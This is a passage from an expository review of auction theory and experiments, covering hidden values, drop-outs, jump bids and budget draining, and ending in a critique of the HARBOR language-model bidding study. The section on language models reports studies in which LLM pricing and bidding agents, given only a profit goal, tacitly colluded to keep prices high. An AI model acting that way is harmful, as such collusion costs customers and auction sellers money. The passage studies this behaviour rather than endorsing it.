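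This rule has an equilibrium in which strong bidders always outbid weak ones. Strong bidders start lower than they would in a single auction and raise their bids in the second auction. After that, the winner gradually cuts its bid to find out how little it can pay, while a strong loser keeps its own bid constant and waits for the winner's bid to fall. When the winner loses, both bidders know that they are both strong, and their bids jump to the high value and stay there.

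If the auctioneer publishes every bid, this kind of separation is possible only when few bidders are likely to be strong. If it publishes only the winning bid, separation is always possible, but pooling is also possible once the condition above holds, and the theory does not predict which will occur.

Pooling can greatly reduce the seller's revenue. With five bidders, each with an even chance of being strong, the seller earns an average of 181 per clock if patient bidders separate and 100 if they pool. Under pooling, the winner is also a random bidder instead of a strong one. When bidders separate, publishing every bid earns the seller slightly more than secrecy, but this advantage vanishes as bidders become more patient. Bergemann and Hörner therefore favour secrecy, and they report the same contrast between the rules in their 2018 article.

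The model allows only two values, which never change, and the authors could not prove that secrecy leads to a single outcome. They also suspect that some disclosure would help the seller when values are partly common, because bidders could then learn about the item from each other.

Disclosure can also lower bids within a single sale. In many procurement auctions, the two best bidders from the first round then make a "best and final offer". Ashkenazi-Golan, Tsodikovich and Viossat (2021), in *I Want to Tell You?*, point out that a bidder who expects news about its opponent can start low and raise its bid only if the opponent turns out to be strong. With enough bidders, competition pushes bids to their highest sensible level whatever the auctioneer reveals, but fewer bidders are needed when it reveals less. With only a few bidders, the best disclosure policy depends on how their values are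 distributed.

### How far people hide in the laboratory

Cason and colleagues tested whether people hide their costs when they should. In their experiment, 192 Purdue University undergraduates played sellers competing for a buyer's contracts, which went to the lowest bidder. Each seller had a cost of 200 or 400, which stayed the same for two auctions against one opponent. A low-cost seller could pass for a high-cost one by bidding 400 in the first auction. Everyone played 50 of these two-auction matches against randomly chosen opponents. The chance that any seller had low costs was 50% in half of the matches and 90% in the other half. In some sessions the sellers saw both bids after the first auction, and in others they saw only the winning bid.

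The table shows how often low-cost sellers bid 400 in the sessions that did not allow higher bids. The predictions assume that sellers care only about average profit.

| Bids published | Chance of low costs | Predicted | All 25 matches | Last 15 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50% | 24% | 8% | 5% |
| Both | 90% | 29% | 12% | 15% |
| Winning bid only | 50% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| Winning bid only | 90% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

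The sellers hid mostly when hiding could work, but at half the predicted rate or less. This gap is harder to explain because the sellers' low bids suggested that they were risk averse. In theory, risk-averse sellers should hide more, because hiding makes them more likely to earn something in the second auction. Cason and colleagues suggest that the sellers may not have seen that hiding reduces risk, or may have enjoyed winning for its own sake.

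Participants also estimated the probability that their opponent had low costs. On average, a bid of 400 lowered this estimate from 50% to 17% in one condition and from 90% to 39% in the other. If every high-cost seller bid 400, the hiding rates in the table imply that the correct estimates were about 5% to 8% and 51% to 58%. So sellers were too suspicious when low costs were less common and too trusting when nearly everyone had them. In the second case, a seller could have exploited that trust by hiding more often.

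In other sessions, sellers could bid well above 400, and high-cost sellers did so in 88% of their bids. A bid of 400 was therefore a poor way for a low-cost seller to hide. Where half the sellers had low costs, it raised opponents' suspicion that the bidder was one of them from 50% to 57%. To hide, a bidder has to imitate how weak bidders actually bid, which may differ from how they should bid in theory. When Cason and colleagues counted only bids at or above the typical high-cost bid, they found hiding rates of 11% and 16% with both bids public, similar to those in the capped sessions.

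Publishing every bid helped the buyer in some cases and hurt in others. When only the winning bid is public, the loser learns more than the winner, so sellers have a reason to bid less aggressively in the first auction, especially when they are least sure of their opponent's costs. In the capped sessions, when half the sellers had low costs, the buyer paid 39 less over two auctions with both bids public than with only the winning bid public. When 90% had low costs, the buyer paid 26 more. With the higher cap, the saving was too small to be reliable, and the extra amount paid rose to 49.

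### Holding bids down together

Bidders can also keep prices low when they have no private information to conceal. Suppose N bidders all value an item at v, and everyone knows it. In a single auction, competition drives their bids up to about v. If they meet repeatedly, they can all bid a low price p and share the wins, on the understanding that they will go back to bidding v if anyone bids more. This is tacit collusion if they never discuss it.

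Each bidder then earns (v − p)/N per auction on average. One that bids slightly more wins v − p immediately and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the low bid is worthwhile if

(v − p)/N × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ v − p,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/N. Two bidders need a δ of at least 0.5, while ten need at least 0.9. Collusion is therefore harder with more bidders, as each one's share shrinks while the reward for cheating stays the same.

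Bidders can also take turns winning, which requires only a public record of who won. Second-price rules suit this arrangement because the bidder whose turn it is can bid its full value and still pay very little, while anyone who outbids it would have to pay that full value.

Tacit collusion and pooling can produce identical records of low bids for different reasons. A pooling bidder bids low so that rivals won't learn its value, while a colluding bidder, whose value rivals may already know, bids low to avoid retaliation. A profiler who sees a rival repeatedly bid far below its value should ask how the rival would respond to a higher bid. Bergemann and Hörner warn against treating low revenue as proof of explicit collusion.

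### Simple learning algorithms

Software can settle on low bids without any of this reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two bidders that used Q-learning, a method that predates language models. The algorithm keeps a running score for each possible bid, usually makes the bid with the highest score, and sometimes tries another at random. Both bidders valued the item at 1, and each simulation ran for a million auctions.

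In second-price auctions, the bidders learned to bid competitively, close to 1, but in first-price auctions their bids settled at an average of 0.24. These algorithms had no memory of past auctions beyond their scores, so they could not have been deliberately punishing cheating. Repeated-game theory also suggests that collusion should be about equally easy in the two formats.

Banchio and Skrzypacz trace the difference to what happens after one bidder outbids the other. Under first-price rules, the winner gains by lowering its bid until it only just wins, so when the loser tries new bids, the two bids tend to converge again at a low price. Under second-price rules, the winner has no incentive to lower its bid because its own bid does not affect what it pays.

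Telling both bidders the lowest bid that would have won made the first-price auctions competitive. Each algorithm could then update the scores of bids it had not made, including its old low bid, which would have lost. More disclosure thus helped the seller here, although it hurts the seller in Bergemann and Hörner's model. In simulations by Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, Q-learning advertisers competed for space beside search results under a variant of second-price rules, and the auctioneer earned substantially more when the algorithms had less detailed information about rival bids. The effect of disclosure evidently depends on both the auction format and how bidders use the information.

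### Language models

Language models can reason about retaliation in words, without practising on a million auctions first. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, mainly studied pairs of model-based sellers that set prices repeatedly. They told each model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Prices quickly rose well above the competitive level, and did so again when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

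Fish and colleagues report similar results for first-price auctions. After each auction, an agent saw its own bid and profit, along with the winning bid if it had lost or the lowest bid that would have won if it had won. It also kept written notes for the next auction. This feedback is essentially the information that made Q-learning bidders compete, so providing it may not protect a seller against language models.

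Small changes in the instructions affected prices. In the pricing market, a prompt that mentioned selling more by charging less led to lower prices than one that only repeated the goal of long-run profit. Similarly, one auction prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often.

The pricing experiments also suggest why the agents held back. When a competitor cut its price, an agent tended to lower its own for several rounds, and this response gradually faded. Fish and colleagues also reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's written reasoning with passages about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than reading the agent's reasoning alone, because it shows that changing the text changes the prices.

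*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* (Tolety, 2025) tested language models in repeated Dutch auctions, where the price moves until someone accepts it. The models acted as sellers, each waiting to accept a payout from a platform, and could not communicate. When there were few bidders, they held out for more than the competitive payout. As the number of bidders grew, they went back to competing, as the incentive condition suggests. Some models coordinated by accepting at an obvious moment, while others waited patiently.

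*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* found in a 2025 experiment with buyers and sellers of metals that models collude more when they can communicate with each other, though such collusion is explicit rather than tacit.

The most direct evidence on how a record of rivals' behaviour affects agents comes from a pricing market, not an auction. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports on language models that set prices as competing sellers. In one version of the market, the cheaper seller takes all the customers, much as the lowest bid wins a contract. Agents that saw the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high when they played each other. Prices moved towards the competitive level when agents saw summaries of their own results and updated their prices less often.

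Bichler and colleagues changed these features one at a time in a second market, where customers partly prefer one seller's product. Changing the form in which agents gave their prices made little difference. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, lowered prices the most. When agents saw full histories and the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their written explanations discussed the rival, compared with 3% to 6% when they saw neither. Each test had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

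The agents could use what they observed to get a predictable rival to raise its price. One rival followed a fixed rule, raising its price after any sale and lowering it otherwise. From the third round, the agent matched this price exactly. The two split the sales, so the rival kept raising its price, and both reached the maximum by round 21.

A rival who learns quickly can exploit the same restraint. In another run, the agent faced an algorithm that used the agent's published prices to calculate what every possible price would have earned. The algorithm priced just below the agent's high price and took 71% of the profits over 300 rounds. The agent kept its price high for about 200 rounds before giving up.

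## English auctions: reading drop-outs, jump bids and budgets

Bidders in an English auction can study each other while the price rises, not only between sales as in sealed-bid auctions. Watching rivals doesn't help with a single private-value item, because each bidder should stay in until the price reaches its own value, whatever the others do. But if the item has a common value, a rival who quits reveals something about what the item is worth. If the same bidders want several items and have limited budgets, each can see how much its rivals have left to spend. Bidders who know they are being watched may also raise the price in large jumps to influence what the others conclude.

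### What a drop-out reveals

*A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) gives the standard account of drop-outs. Suppose three companies bid for an oil lease that is worth the average of their private estimates. The estimates are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $150 million. Here they are $60 million, $90 million and $120 million, so the lease is worth $90 million.

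In equilibrium, each company asks what the lease would be worth if all its remaining rivals quit at the current price, and it stays in until the price reaches that amount. If nobody has quit when the price reaches 60, the company with an estimate of 60 reasons that rivals who quit now would also have estimates of 60. The lease would then be worth 60, so the company quits.

The other two companies now know the lowest estimate. The company with an estimate of 90 imagines that its last rival also has 90, which would make the lease worth (60 + 90 + 90)/3, or 80. It quits at 80, and the company with an estimate of 120 pays 80 for a lease worth 90. The loser doesn't regret quitting, because its rival would have stayed in until 100.

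In a sealed second-price auction, the company with an estimate of 90 would have to guess the lowest estimate. If its own estimate ties for the highest, the lowest one averages 45, so it bids 75. In the table, the two higher estimates stay at 90 and 120 while the lowest one varies.

| Lowest estimate | Value of lease | English price | Winner's profit | Sealed second-price price | Winner's profit |
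|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75 | 65 | 10 | 75 | 0 |
| 45 | 85 | 75 | 10 | 75 | 10 |
| 60 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 75 | 15 |

The English price follows the value of the lease, so the winner's profit no longer depends on the lowest estimate.

Reading drop-outs does not raise bidders' combined profit. In this example, the average price is the same in the English and sealed auctions. Milgrom and Weber prove that the English auction's average price is at least as high as the sealed auction's when one high estimate makes others more likely, as with geological tests of the same oil field. This is because a winner profits from information that the price does not reflect, and the English price reflects every loser's estimate.

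A company that ignores drop-outs while its rivals read them can still lose money. Suppose the lowest bidder quits at 15, and a company with an estimate of 90 plans to stay in until 75 regardless. If its last rival has an estimate of 96, that rival quits at 69, and the company pays 69 for a lease worth 67. If the company had taken the drop-out into account, it would have quit at 65.

With only two bidders, the first drop-out ends the auction, so neither bidder can use it to adjust a bid. The English auction is then equivalent to a sealed second-price auction.

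To work out a rival's estimate from its drop-out price, a bidder has to know how the rival decides when to quit, and a profile can help with this. Suppose the company that quit at 60 is timid and always quits at half its estimate, so its estimate was 120. Only one of the two remaining companies knows this. Its estimate is 90 and its rival's is 96. The rival assumes the company that dropped out had an estimate of 60, and quits at 84. The lease is worth 102, so the company with the profile wins and makes 18. Without the profile, it would have quit at 80 and made nothing.

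The profile has value here because the other rival lacks it. *Why are open ascending auctions popular?* (Offerman, Romagnoli and Ziegler, 2020) describes a 2002 result by Bikhchandani and colleagues that the auction also has equilibria in which all the early quitters leave at some fixed fraction of the usual price. If everyone knows the fraction, they correct for it and the outcome stays the same.

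### How well people read drop-outs

Levin, Kagel and Richard (1996), in *Revenue Effects and Information Processing in English Common Value Auctions*, found that people used drop-out prices along with their own information, as the theory predicts. But a simpler signal-averaging rule described their bids better than equilibrium did. Under this rule, a bidder stays in until the price reaches the plain average of its own estimate and those that earlier drop-outs revealed. After the drop-out at 60, a company with an estimate of 90 would quit at 75 instead of 80.

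The experiment's design helped separate the two rules. Values and errors were uniformly distributed, so only the lowest and highest estimates are informative about the item's value, and the best guess is halfway between them. If drop-outs have revealed estimates of 60 and 70, an equilibrium bidder with an estimate of 100 ignores the 70 and stays in until the price reaches 80. A signal-averaging bidder averages all three estimates and quits at about 77.

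Averaging protects bidders from the winner's curse even if they don't understand it, because the eventual winner has usually seen several lower estimates and lowered its own limit in response. These lower limits can reduce the seller's revenue. Levin and colleagues found that English auctions raised more revenue than first-price auctions only when bidders did not suffer from a strong winner's curse. Among inexperienced bidders, first-price auctions raised more.

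English and first-price auctions differ in their pricing rules as well as in what bidders can see. Offerman and colleagues isolated the effect of seeing drop-outs. In their experiment, 300 people, mostly students in Amsterdam, bid in groups of five over 30 rounds. The items had a common value that averaged 100, and each bidder received an estimate with a typical error of 35. In the first format, the price rose on a clock and nobody could see who had quit. The second was identical except that everyone saw the drop-out prices. In the third, an "oral outcry" auction, people called out bids of any size. The winner paid the second-highest bid in all three formats.

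| Format | Equilibrium price | Actual average price |
|---|---|---|
| Clock, drop-outs hidden | 95.8 | 103.4 |
| Clock, drop-outs visible | 97.4 | 103.9 |
| Oral outcry | no clear prediction | 112.2 |

Showing bidders the prices at which others dropped out made no reliable difference to revenue, and it made the final price a worse guide to the item's value. One reason is that bidders relied too heavily on the latest drop-out price. The fourth person to quit sets the final price. When the third drop-out price was 10 higher, that person quit at a price about 7 higher, but when their own estimate of the value was 10 higher, they quit only about 1 higher. The rule that best predicts the item's value from the same information gives the two nearly equal weight, at 2.9 and 2.5.

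Early drop-outs also carried little information. People who scored as less generous in a separate task tended to stay in longer when others could see them quit. Offerman and colleagues suggest they did so out of spite, which Andreoni and colleagues also saw in their second-price auctions. A bidder who stays in too long early on risks almost nothing, because they can leave as soon as someone else does.

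These habits varied greatly from person to person, which makes them useful for profiling. In a regression of the first drop-out prices, a person's estimate and the round explained only 12% of the variation, but adding each person's usual level raised this to 43%. For the fourth drop-outs, the regression explained 82% with or without that addition. Knowing who has quit is therefore most useful for interpreting the first drop-outs, which are the hardest to read.

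### Jump bids

A jump bid raises the price by much more than the rules require. When the Praetorian Guard auctioned the Roman empire in AD 193, Julianus answered a bid of 20,000 sesterces per soldier with one of 25,000 and won, but he failed to pay.

Christopher Avery showed in 1998 that, in theory, a bidder can rationally use a jump bid to intimidate a rival in equilibrium when values are partly common. A convincing jump works like a reputation for aggressive bidding in repeated auctions. In the game where an item is worth the sum of two bidders' numbers, a reputation for bidding 1 above equilibrium raised one bidder's average profit from 0.50 to 1.15 and cut the other's from 0.50 to 0.15. Ignoring the cost of the jump itself, the two bidders together make 0.30 more, at the seller's expense.

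A jump bid works only if the rival responds to it, and the rival has little reason to. A rival that keeps to its equilibrium bid makes 0.12 instead of 0.15. The jumper, if it still carries out its threat, makes only 0.46, less than it would have made without jumping. A jump also costs money when the rival would have quit at a lower price. With private values, a rival should ignore jumps.

Jump bids can also hide information. If someone opens the oil auction at 75, the company with an estimate of 60 never enters, and the others learn only that its estimate is below 75. Offerman and colleagues tested whether people use jumps this way and found that they mostly didn't. Bids in the oral outcry auctions revealed about as much about the item's value as bids on the visible clock did.

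People instead made rash jumps that lost them money, paying 112 on average for items worth about 100. People prone to overvaluing things they already owned also overpaid by staying in too long, perhaps because the auction treated the highest bidder as the provisional owner. In eBay sales of a popular phone, final prices were 14% higher when the average increase between bids was above the median. Successful intimidation should lower prices, so this looks more like impatience, although the data cannot establish causation. A profiler should therefore be slow to infer a high estimate from a stranger's jump bid.

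### Draining a rival's budget

When several items are for sale, a bidder may gain by raising the price of something it doesn't want, so that a rival has less money left for the next item. Suppose an auctioneer sells a clock and then a painting in two English auctions. The clock is worth $40,000 to a museum and $100,000 to a hotel, and the painting is worth $100,000 to each. The museum has $80,000 to spend and the hotel has $90,000. In the second auction, each can bid no more than it has left. The table gives amounts in thousands of dollars.

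| What happens in the clock auction | Clock | Painting | Museum's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum stops at 40 | Hotel pays 40 | Museum pays 50 | 50 |
| Museum pushes to 80 and the hotel stays in | Hotel pays 80 | Museum pays 10 | 90 |
| Museum pushes and the hotel quits at 70 | Museum pays 70 | Hotel pays 10 | −30 |

If the hotel quits at 70, the museum loses 30 on the clock and has only 10 left, so it cannot win the painting. Let p be the chance that the hotel stays in until 80, and suppose that otherwise it quits at 70. Pushing then pays if

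90p − 30(1 − p) ≥ 50,

which means that p must be at least two-thirds.

The museum can also push the price only part of the way, but the risk grows as the price rises. If it stops at a price of x, its profit is x + 10. Raising the price by one more unit adds 1 to that profit if the hotel stays in, but costs the museum about 2x − 30 if the hotel quits. At a price of 40, raising it again is worthwhile only if the chance of the hotel quitting is below about 2%, and at 70 only if it is below 1%.

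The hotel values the clock at 100, but if it knows the museum's budget and looks ahead, it will quit well below that price. If it wins the clock at a price x above 10, it makes 100 − x and has too little left to win the painting. If it lets the museum win the clock at x, the museum has 80 − x left, so the hotel gets the painting for that amount and makes 20 + x. Quitting is better for the hotel once the price passes 40. Against such a hotel, the museum should stop pushing up the price just before 40. To justify pushing further, the museum's profile of the hotel must include its budget and values, and evidence that it either does not look ahead or does not know the museum's budget.

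Draining a rival's budget can work even if the rival is well informed, provided it would gain nothing by quitting. *Multiple-Object Auctions with Budget Constrained Bidders* (Benoît and Krishna, 1999) gives an example in which everyone knows all the values and budgets. Item A, which is sold first, is worth 50 to every bidder, and item B is worth 40. The three bidders have 100, 80 and 20. If the richest bidder won A, the second-richest would still have 80 and would bid B up to 40, so neither would profit from B. The second-richest therefore has no reason to drop out of the bidding for A before 50. The richest bidder lets the second-richest win A at just under 50, which leaves that rival with about 30, and then buys B for 30 at a profit of 10. The richest bidder could have afforded both items at full value, but would have made no profit.

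In this model, selling the more valuable item first never lowers the seller's revenue and sometimes raises it. *Auction design and order of sale with budget-constrained bidders* confirmed this advantage in a laboratory experiment with three bidders and two items, and found that first-price auctions raised more than English ones. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Perfect Equilibria in Budget-Constrained Sequential Auctions* (Pitchik and Schotter, 1988), participants knew everything about each other's position. Budgets affected how they bid, and prices were generally close to those of an equilibrium that allows for occasional small mistakes. This suggests that people can reason about a rival's budget when they know it, though in the field they usually have to estimate it.

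Assessing rivals' budgets was a main part of the telephone company GTE's preparation for a US government auction of radio licences, according to an account by Salant (1997) that Benoît and Krishna cite. Salant also describes the advantage of bidding on less important licences to make rivals spend more on them.

However, a budget may be a limit the bidder chose rather than a fixed amount of cash. GTE's management set its team's budget partly from what it thought the licences were worth. Benoît and Krishna show that bidders who choose their own budgets before the sale choose limits that constrain their bidding. A profiler who has worked out a rival's limit should allow for the rival's managers raising it.

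### Forecasting prices in a spectrum auction

*Winning Play in Spectrum Auctions* (Bulow, Levin and Milgrom, 2009) describes how SpectrumCo, a group of cable television companies, used rivals' budgets to forecast prices. In 2006, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,122 wireless licences simultaneously over 161 rounds. SpectrumCo wanted to build a new national network, but it risked spending billions on some regions and then finding the rest unaffordable.

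The forecast relied on each bidder's exposure, which is the total it would have to pay if all its current bids won. A company with a fixed budget and an interest in many licences keeps bidding more as prices rise, until its exposure levels off near its budget. If most of the money comes from such companies, their total exposure predicts final revenue long before prices reach their final level. Total exposure in this auction peaked at $14.2 billion in round 11, and final revenue was $13.9 billion. From round 15 onwards, the forecast was never wrong by more than 10%, although the total price in round 15 was still 40% below its final level. In eight of the ten FCC auctions that Bulow and colleagues tabulate, exposure reached 90% of final revenue while actual revenue was still less than half its final level.

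SpectrumCo first used a jump bid to find out whether large regional licences were affordable. Prices were rising at the same rate everywhere, so cheap inland regions were likely to sell before the expensive coasts. In round 9, SpectrumCo doubled the prices for the Northeast and the West. It did not expect these bids to win, and mainly wanted to settle the most uncertain prices first.

The order in which licences are sold can affect a bidder's profit. Suppose licences A and B are worth 10 to a bidder together and nothing separately. The price needed to win A could be anywhere from 0 to 10, and for B anywhere from 0 to 6. If B sells first, the bidder should bid up to 5 for it and makes 2.08 on average. If A sells first, the bidder should bid up to 7 for it and makes 2.45 on average, because it faces the more uncertain price before it has spent anything.

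The jump also pressured a group of satellite television companies that wanted a national network too. They had two hours to decide whether to raise their bids by hundreds of millions of dollars, and they soon left the auction.

By the end of that day, the high bids totalled just over $5 billion on the large regional licences but only $737 million on the smaller licences, which covered more spectrum in total. If all the bidders together had about $14 billion, too little money would be left to bring the smaller licences up to the same price. SpectrumCo switched to them the next morning, the only major bidder to do so this early. It eventually paid $2.4 billion for licences covering 91% of the population, or $0.45 per unit of spectrum (one megahertz covering one person). The four other largest buyers paid an average of $0.68.

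Bulow and colleagues calculate that SpectrumCo saved more than $1.1 billion relative to that average. They had advised SpectrumCo in the auction, so they were assessing their own advice, and they acknowledge that luck contributed. The estimate also assumes that SpectrumCo would otherwise have bought the same amount of spectrum at the others' average price, when it might have bought less or given up. The evidence that exposure predicted revenue is stronger than the savings estimate because it covers several auctions and does not depend on what SpectrumCo would have done.

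SpectrumCo also had to consider what its own bids revealed. When a rival outbid it for a minor licence such as Lexington, Kentucky, letting the rival win would have used up some of the rival's money. SpectrumCo was buying about 40% of the smaller spectrum, so it could expect to save about 40 cents elsewhere for every dollar the rival spent. But conceding might have encouraged rivals to challenge it in New York, where another round of bidding could cost $50 million, so SpectrumCo almost always kept bidding.

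The forecast fails when a large bidder isn't trying to spend its budget. In a 2008 auction, exposure peaked at $25.6 billion but revenue was only $19.6 billion. Much of the gap came from Google, which bid $4.7 billion on a national package. Google wanted the bidding to reach a threshold that would oblige the winner to open its network to other companies' devices and software. Google stopped once the bidding had passed the threshold and Verizon had outbid it. People in the industry had widely discussed this possibility beforehand, so a forecaster who profiled Google separately could have left its bid out of the total.

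## The HARBOR experiment: language-model bidders that profile rivals

Jiang and colleagues built a housing auction called HARBOR (Housing Auction for Reasoning, Bidding, and Opponent Recognition) and used it to test whether a language-model agent earns more when it profiles its rivals. The bidders want several items, have limited money and can see each other's bids, the same features that made budgets important in the spectrum auctions.

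### The auction and its forerunner

HARBOR extends AucArena, a simulated auction introduced in *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). In AucArena's standard contest, three bidders compete for ten items in a series of English auctions. Each item starts at between $1,000 and $5,000 and resells for twice its starting price. Bidders don't know the resale value and all receive an estimate that is 10% too high, which exposes them to the winner's curse. GPT-4 generally did better than the other language models, but a simple program that always made the smallest allowed raise and stopped after a fixed number of bids on each item beat most of the models in most settings.

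HARBOR replaces the items with houses. A standard auction has ten houses and three agents, which run on the same language model and have $1,000,000 each. The agents again overestimate every resale value by 10%. In one example, a rural house starts at $200,000 and resells for $500,000, so every agent thinks it is worth $550,000. The winner pays $340,000 and makes $160,000.

HARBOR also gives agents tastes, through personas such as a retired nurse who wants a smaller home or a young designer who wants to live in the city centre. A property expert helped create the ten personas, and GPT-4o wrote descriptions of houses that would appeal to each one. The persona is part of the agent's instructions, but it doesn't affect what the agent earns, because a house resells for the same amount whoever buys it.

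The houses therefore have a common value, and because every agent has the same estimate, an agent learns nothing new about what a house is worth when a rival drops out. A profile is useful only for predicting how rivals will bid and where they will spend their money.

Jiang and colleagues measure success by the profit rate, which is an agent's profit as a percentage of what it would make by buying every house at its starting price. If three agents split the available profit equally and paid only starting prices, each would score 33.3%.

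### What a taste costs

In the first experiments, which used GPT-4o-mini, agents with personas gave top priority to the houses that suited them and repeatedly raised their bids on them. An agent without a persona prioritized whichever houses came up next. Jiang and colleagues then varied the persona of one agent, the test agent, and measured every agent's profit rate.

| Test agent's persona | Test agent | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Average |
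|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.56 | 24.59 | 24.08 | 27.74 |
| Different from both rivals' | 31.75 | 32.35 | 23.60 | 29.23 |
| Same as Rival 2's | 26.81 | 29.72 | 22.88 | 26.47 |
| Same as both rivals' | 25.22 | 21.66 | 18.97 | 21.95 |

The test agent's profit rate fell from 34.56% to 31.75% when it received a persona, and fell further when rivals shared that persona. Jiang and colleagues conclude that preferences distract agents from making money, which is plausible, but the initial 2.8-point drop is too small to show it. Their significance test across all four settings gives a p-value of 0.067, and its figures imply that profit rates typically varied by about 10 points between auctions. In the second row, all three agents are in the same position, each with its own persona, yet Rival 1's profit rate was 8.8 points higher than Rival 2's.

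The average profit rate rose when the test agent received its own persona, and fell well below its original level when all three agents shared one. Resale values don't depend on who buys, so the agents' combined profit can rise only if more houses sell or prices fall. Different tastes probably spread the bidding across more houses, while shared tastes concentrate it on a few. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in AucArena when they told some bidders to maximise profit and others to win as many items as possible. As budgets grew, the profit-maximisers came to specialise in expensive items and the others in cheap ones.

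### From bids to a profile

After each sale, the profiling agent updates its ten persona weights for each rival in a separate prompt. The prompt contains the house's description, the bidding history, and an instruction to consider how often the rival raised its bid and what each bidder has won so far.

In one published example, a rival bid $150,000 for a house near the city centre and everyone else withdrew. The model interpreted the bid as strong interest in urban property, so it raised the rival's weight for city dwellers from 0.7 to 0.8 and lowered its weight for rural buyers from −0.8 to −0.9. The bid is weak evidence of such a preference, because the houses in the published examples resell for at least 2.5 times their starting price. Any agent with enough money has reason to make one unopposed bid, whatever its preferences. A rival that keeps raising its bid against competition reveals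 much more about what it prefers.

To score a profile, Jiang and colleagues turn the weights into probabilities by adding a constant that brings the lowest weight to zero, then dividing by the total. For a rival with one persona, the score is

−ln(probability given to the true persona),

so lower is better. This is a case of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A uniform guess gives each of the ten personas a probability of 10% and scores 2.30.

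In one published profile, the rival's true persona was the ninth on the list. After ten houses, the agent had correctly given that persona the highest weight, 0.4. The tenth persona was next at 0.3, and the lowest weight was −1. After the conversion, though, the ninth persona's probability is only 17.5%, for a score of 1.74. The score understates how much the agent has learned because the conversion adds 1 to every weight, which gives even a persona with a weight of zero, for which the agent has no evidence either way, a probability of 12.5%.

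Some rivals blended two personas, and the profiling agent's scores for them were lower. Jiang and colleagues conclude that blended rivals are more predictable. But the raw scores are not comparable, because a uniform guess also scores lower for two personas (about 1.60) than for one. If the rival in the example had blended the ninth and tenth personas, the same profile would have scored 1.09 instead of 1.74, but its improvement over a uniform guess would have been slightly smaller, at about 0.52 instead of 0.56.

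Profiles became more accurate as the number of houses matching each rival's persona rose from none to four, because rivals had more chances to reveal their tastes. Accuracy fell as the number of rivals rose from two to six. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to longer bidding logs, which are harder for the model to interpret. Another possible cause is that up to seven agents shared fifteen houses, which may have left fewer houses to match each persona.

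### The strategy module

The agent uses its profiles in two ways. After each sale, it rates every remaining house from 1 to 3 for priority, taking into account its own persona, its budget and what it believes about rivals. Then, each time it has to bid, a separate strategy prompt makes it choose one of six actions:

- raise the bid because the house is a top priority
- raise the bid to drain rivals' budgets, especially if a rival values the house highly
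- raise the bid because the budget allows it
- quit to save money for higher priorities
- quit because too little profit is left
- quit to avoid a costly bidding war.

The prompt encourages draining. It advises the agent not to let rivals win too easily and to bid on houses they value, and it notes that losing bidders pay nothing. In one example, an agent with a farmer persona and $580,000 left bids for a suburban starter home it doesn't particularly want, reasoning that the rival currently making the most profit seems likely to want it.

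As the clock and painting example showed, draining can backfire if the rival quits early. The persona weights indicate what a rival likes, but not the price at which it will quit. The prompts also list each rival's winning bids, which show how much it has spent, but not its starting budget.

Two other instructions may distort the bidding. The agents' stated goal is to make the highest profit "compared to all other bidders", so making a rival overpay helps an agent toward that goal even if it earns the agent nothing. The prompt also suggests quitting when the remaining profit is $300 or less, a tiny margin for a house. An agent that thinks a house is worth $550,000 could bid as much as $549,700, and if it won at that price and the house resold for $500,000, the agent would lose $49,700.

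### The main result

Jiang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, for the main experiment. Every agent had a persona that matched two of the ten houses. Only the test agent had any information about its rivals' tastes, except in the last row of the table. The last column is the sum of the three profit rates.

| What the test agent has | Test agent | Rival 1 | Rival 2 | Combined |
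|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theory of mind | 23.45 | 24.08 | 22.27 | 69.80 |
| Rivals' true personas | 26.18 | 24.76 | 24.89 | 75.83 |
| Inferred personas and a trained strategy | 30.01 | 21.55 | 23.61 | 75.17 |
| Inferred personas and the six-option strategy | 32.54 | 21.14 | 22.08 | 75.76 |
| True personas and the six-option strategy | 35.81 | 21.32 | 22.03 | 79.16 |
| Second-order theory of mind (all agents profile and use strategy) | 22.68 | 24.42 | 25.01 | 72.11 |

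Knowing the rivals' true personas raised the test agent's profit rate by only 2.7 points. Adding the six-option strategy brought the total gain to 12.4 points. When the agent had to infer the personas itself, the gain was 9.1 points, and it won both of its matching houses in every auction.

The table has no error bars. According to the paper, each experiment ran five times, but the significance tests imply 15 auctions per setting, perhaps because the personas rotated among the three agents. The test results are enough to calculate approximate 95% confidence intervals for the gains.

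| Setting compared with no theory of mind | Gain in points | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True personas | 2.7 | −5 to 10 |
| Inferred personas and trained strategy | 6.6 | −2 to 15 |
| Inferred personas and six-option strategy | 9.1 | 0 to 18 |
| True personas and six-option strategy | 12.4 | 5 to 20 |

Combining true personas with strategy almost certainly helped. The evidence that combining inferred personas with strategy helped is borderline (p = 0.046). Jiang and colleagues compared three strategy settings with the baseline, and the usual correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017.

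Even these intervals may be too narrow. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. If auctions with the same personas and houses therefore played out similarly, the 15 auctions provide less evidence than 15 independent ones would.

### The missing control

The larger problem is that no setting gives the agent the strategy module without a profile. The test agent's results can be arranged to show this missing setting.

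| | No strategy module | Six-option strategy |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 23.45 | not tested |
| Inferred personas | not tested | 32.54 |
| True personas | 26.18 | 35.81 |

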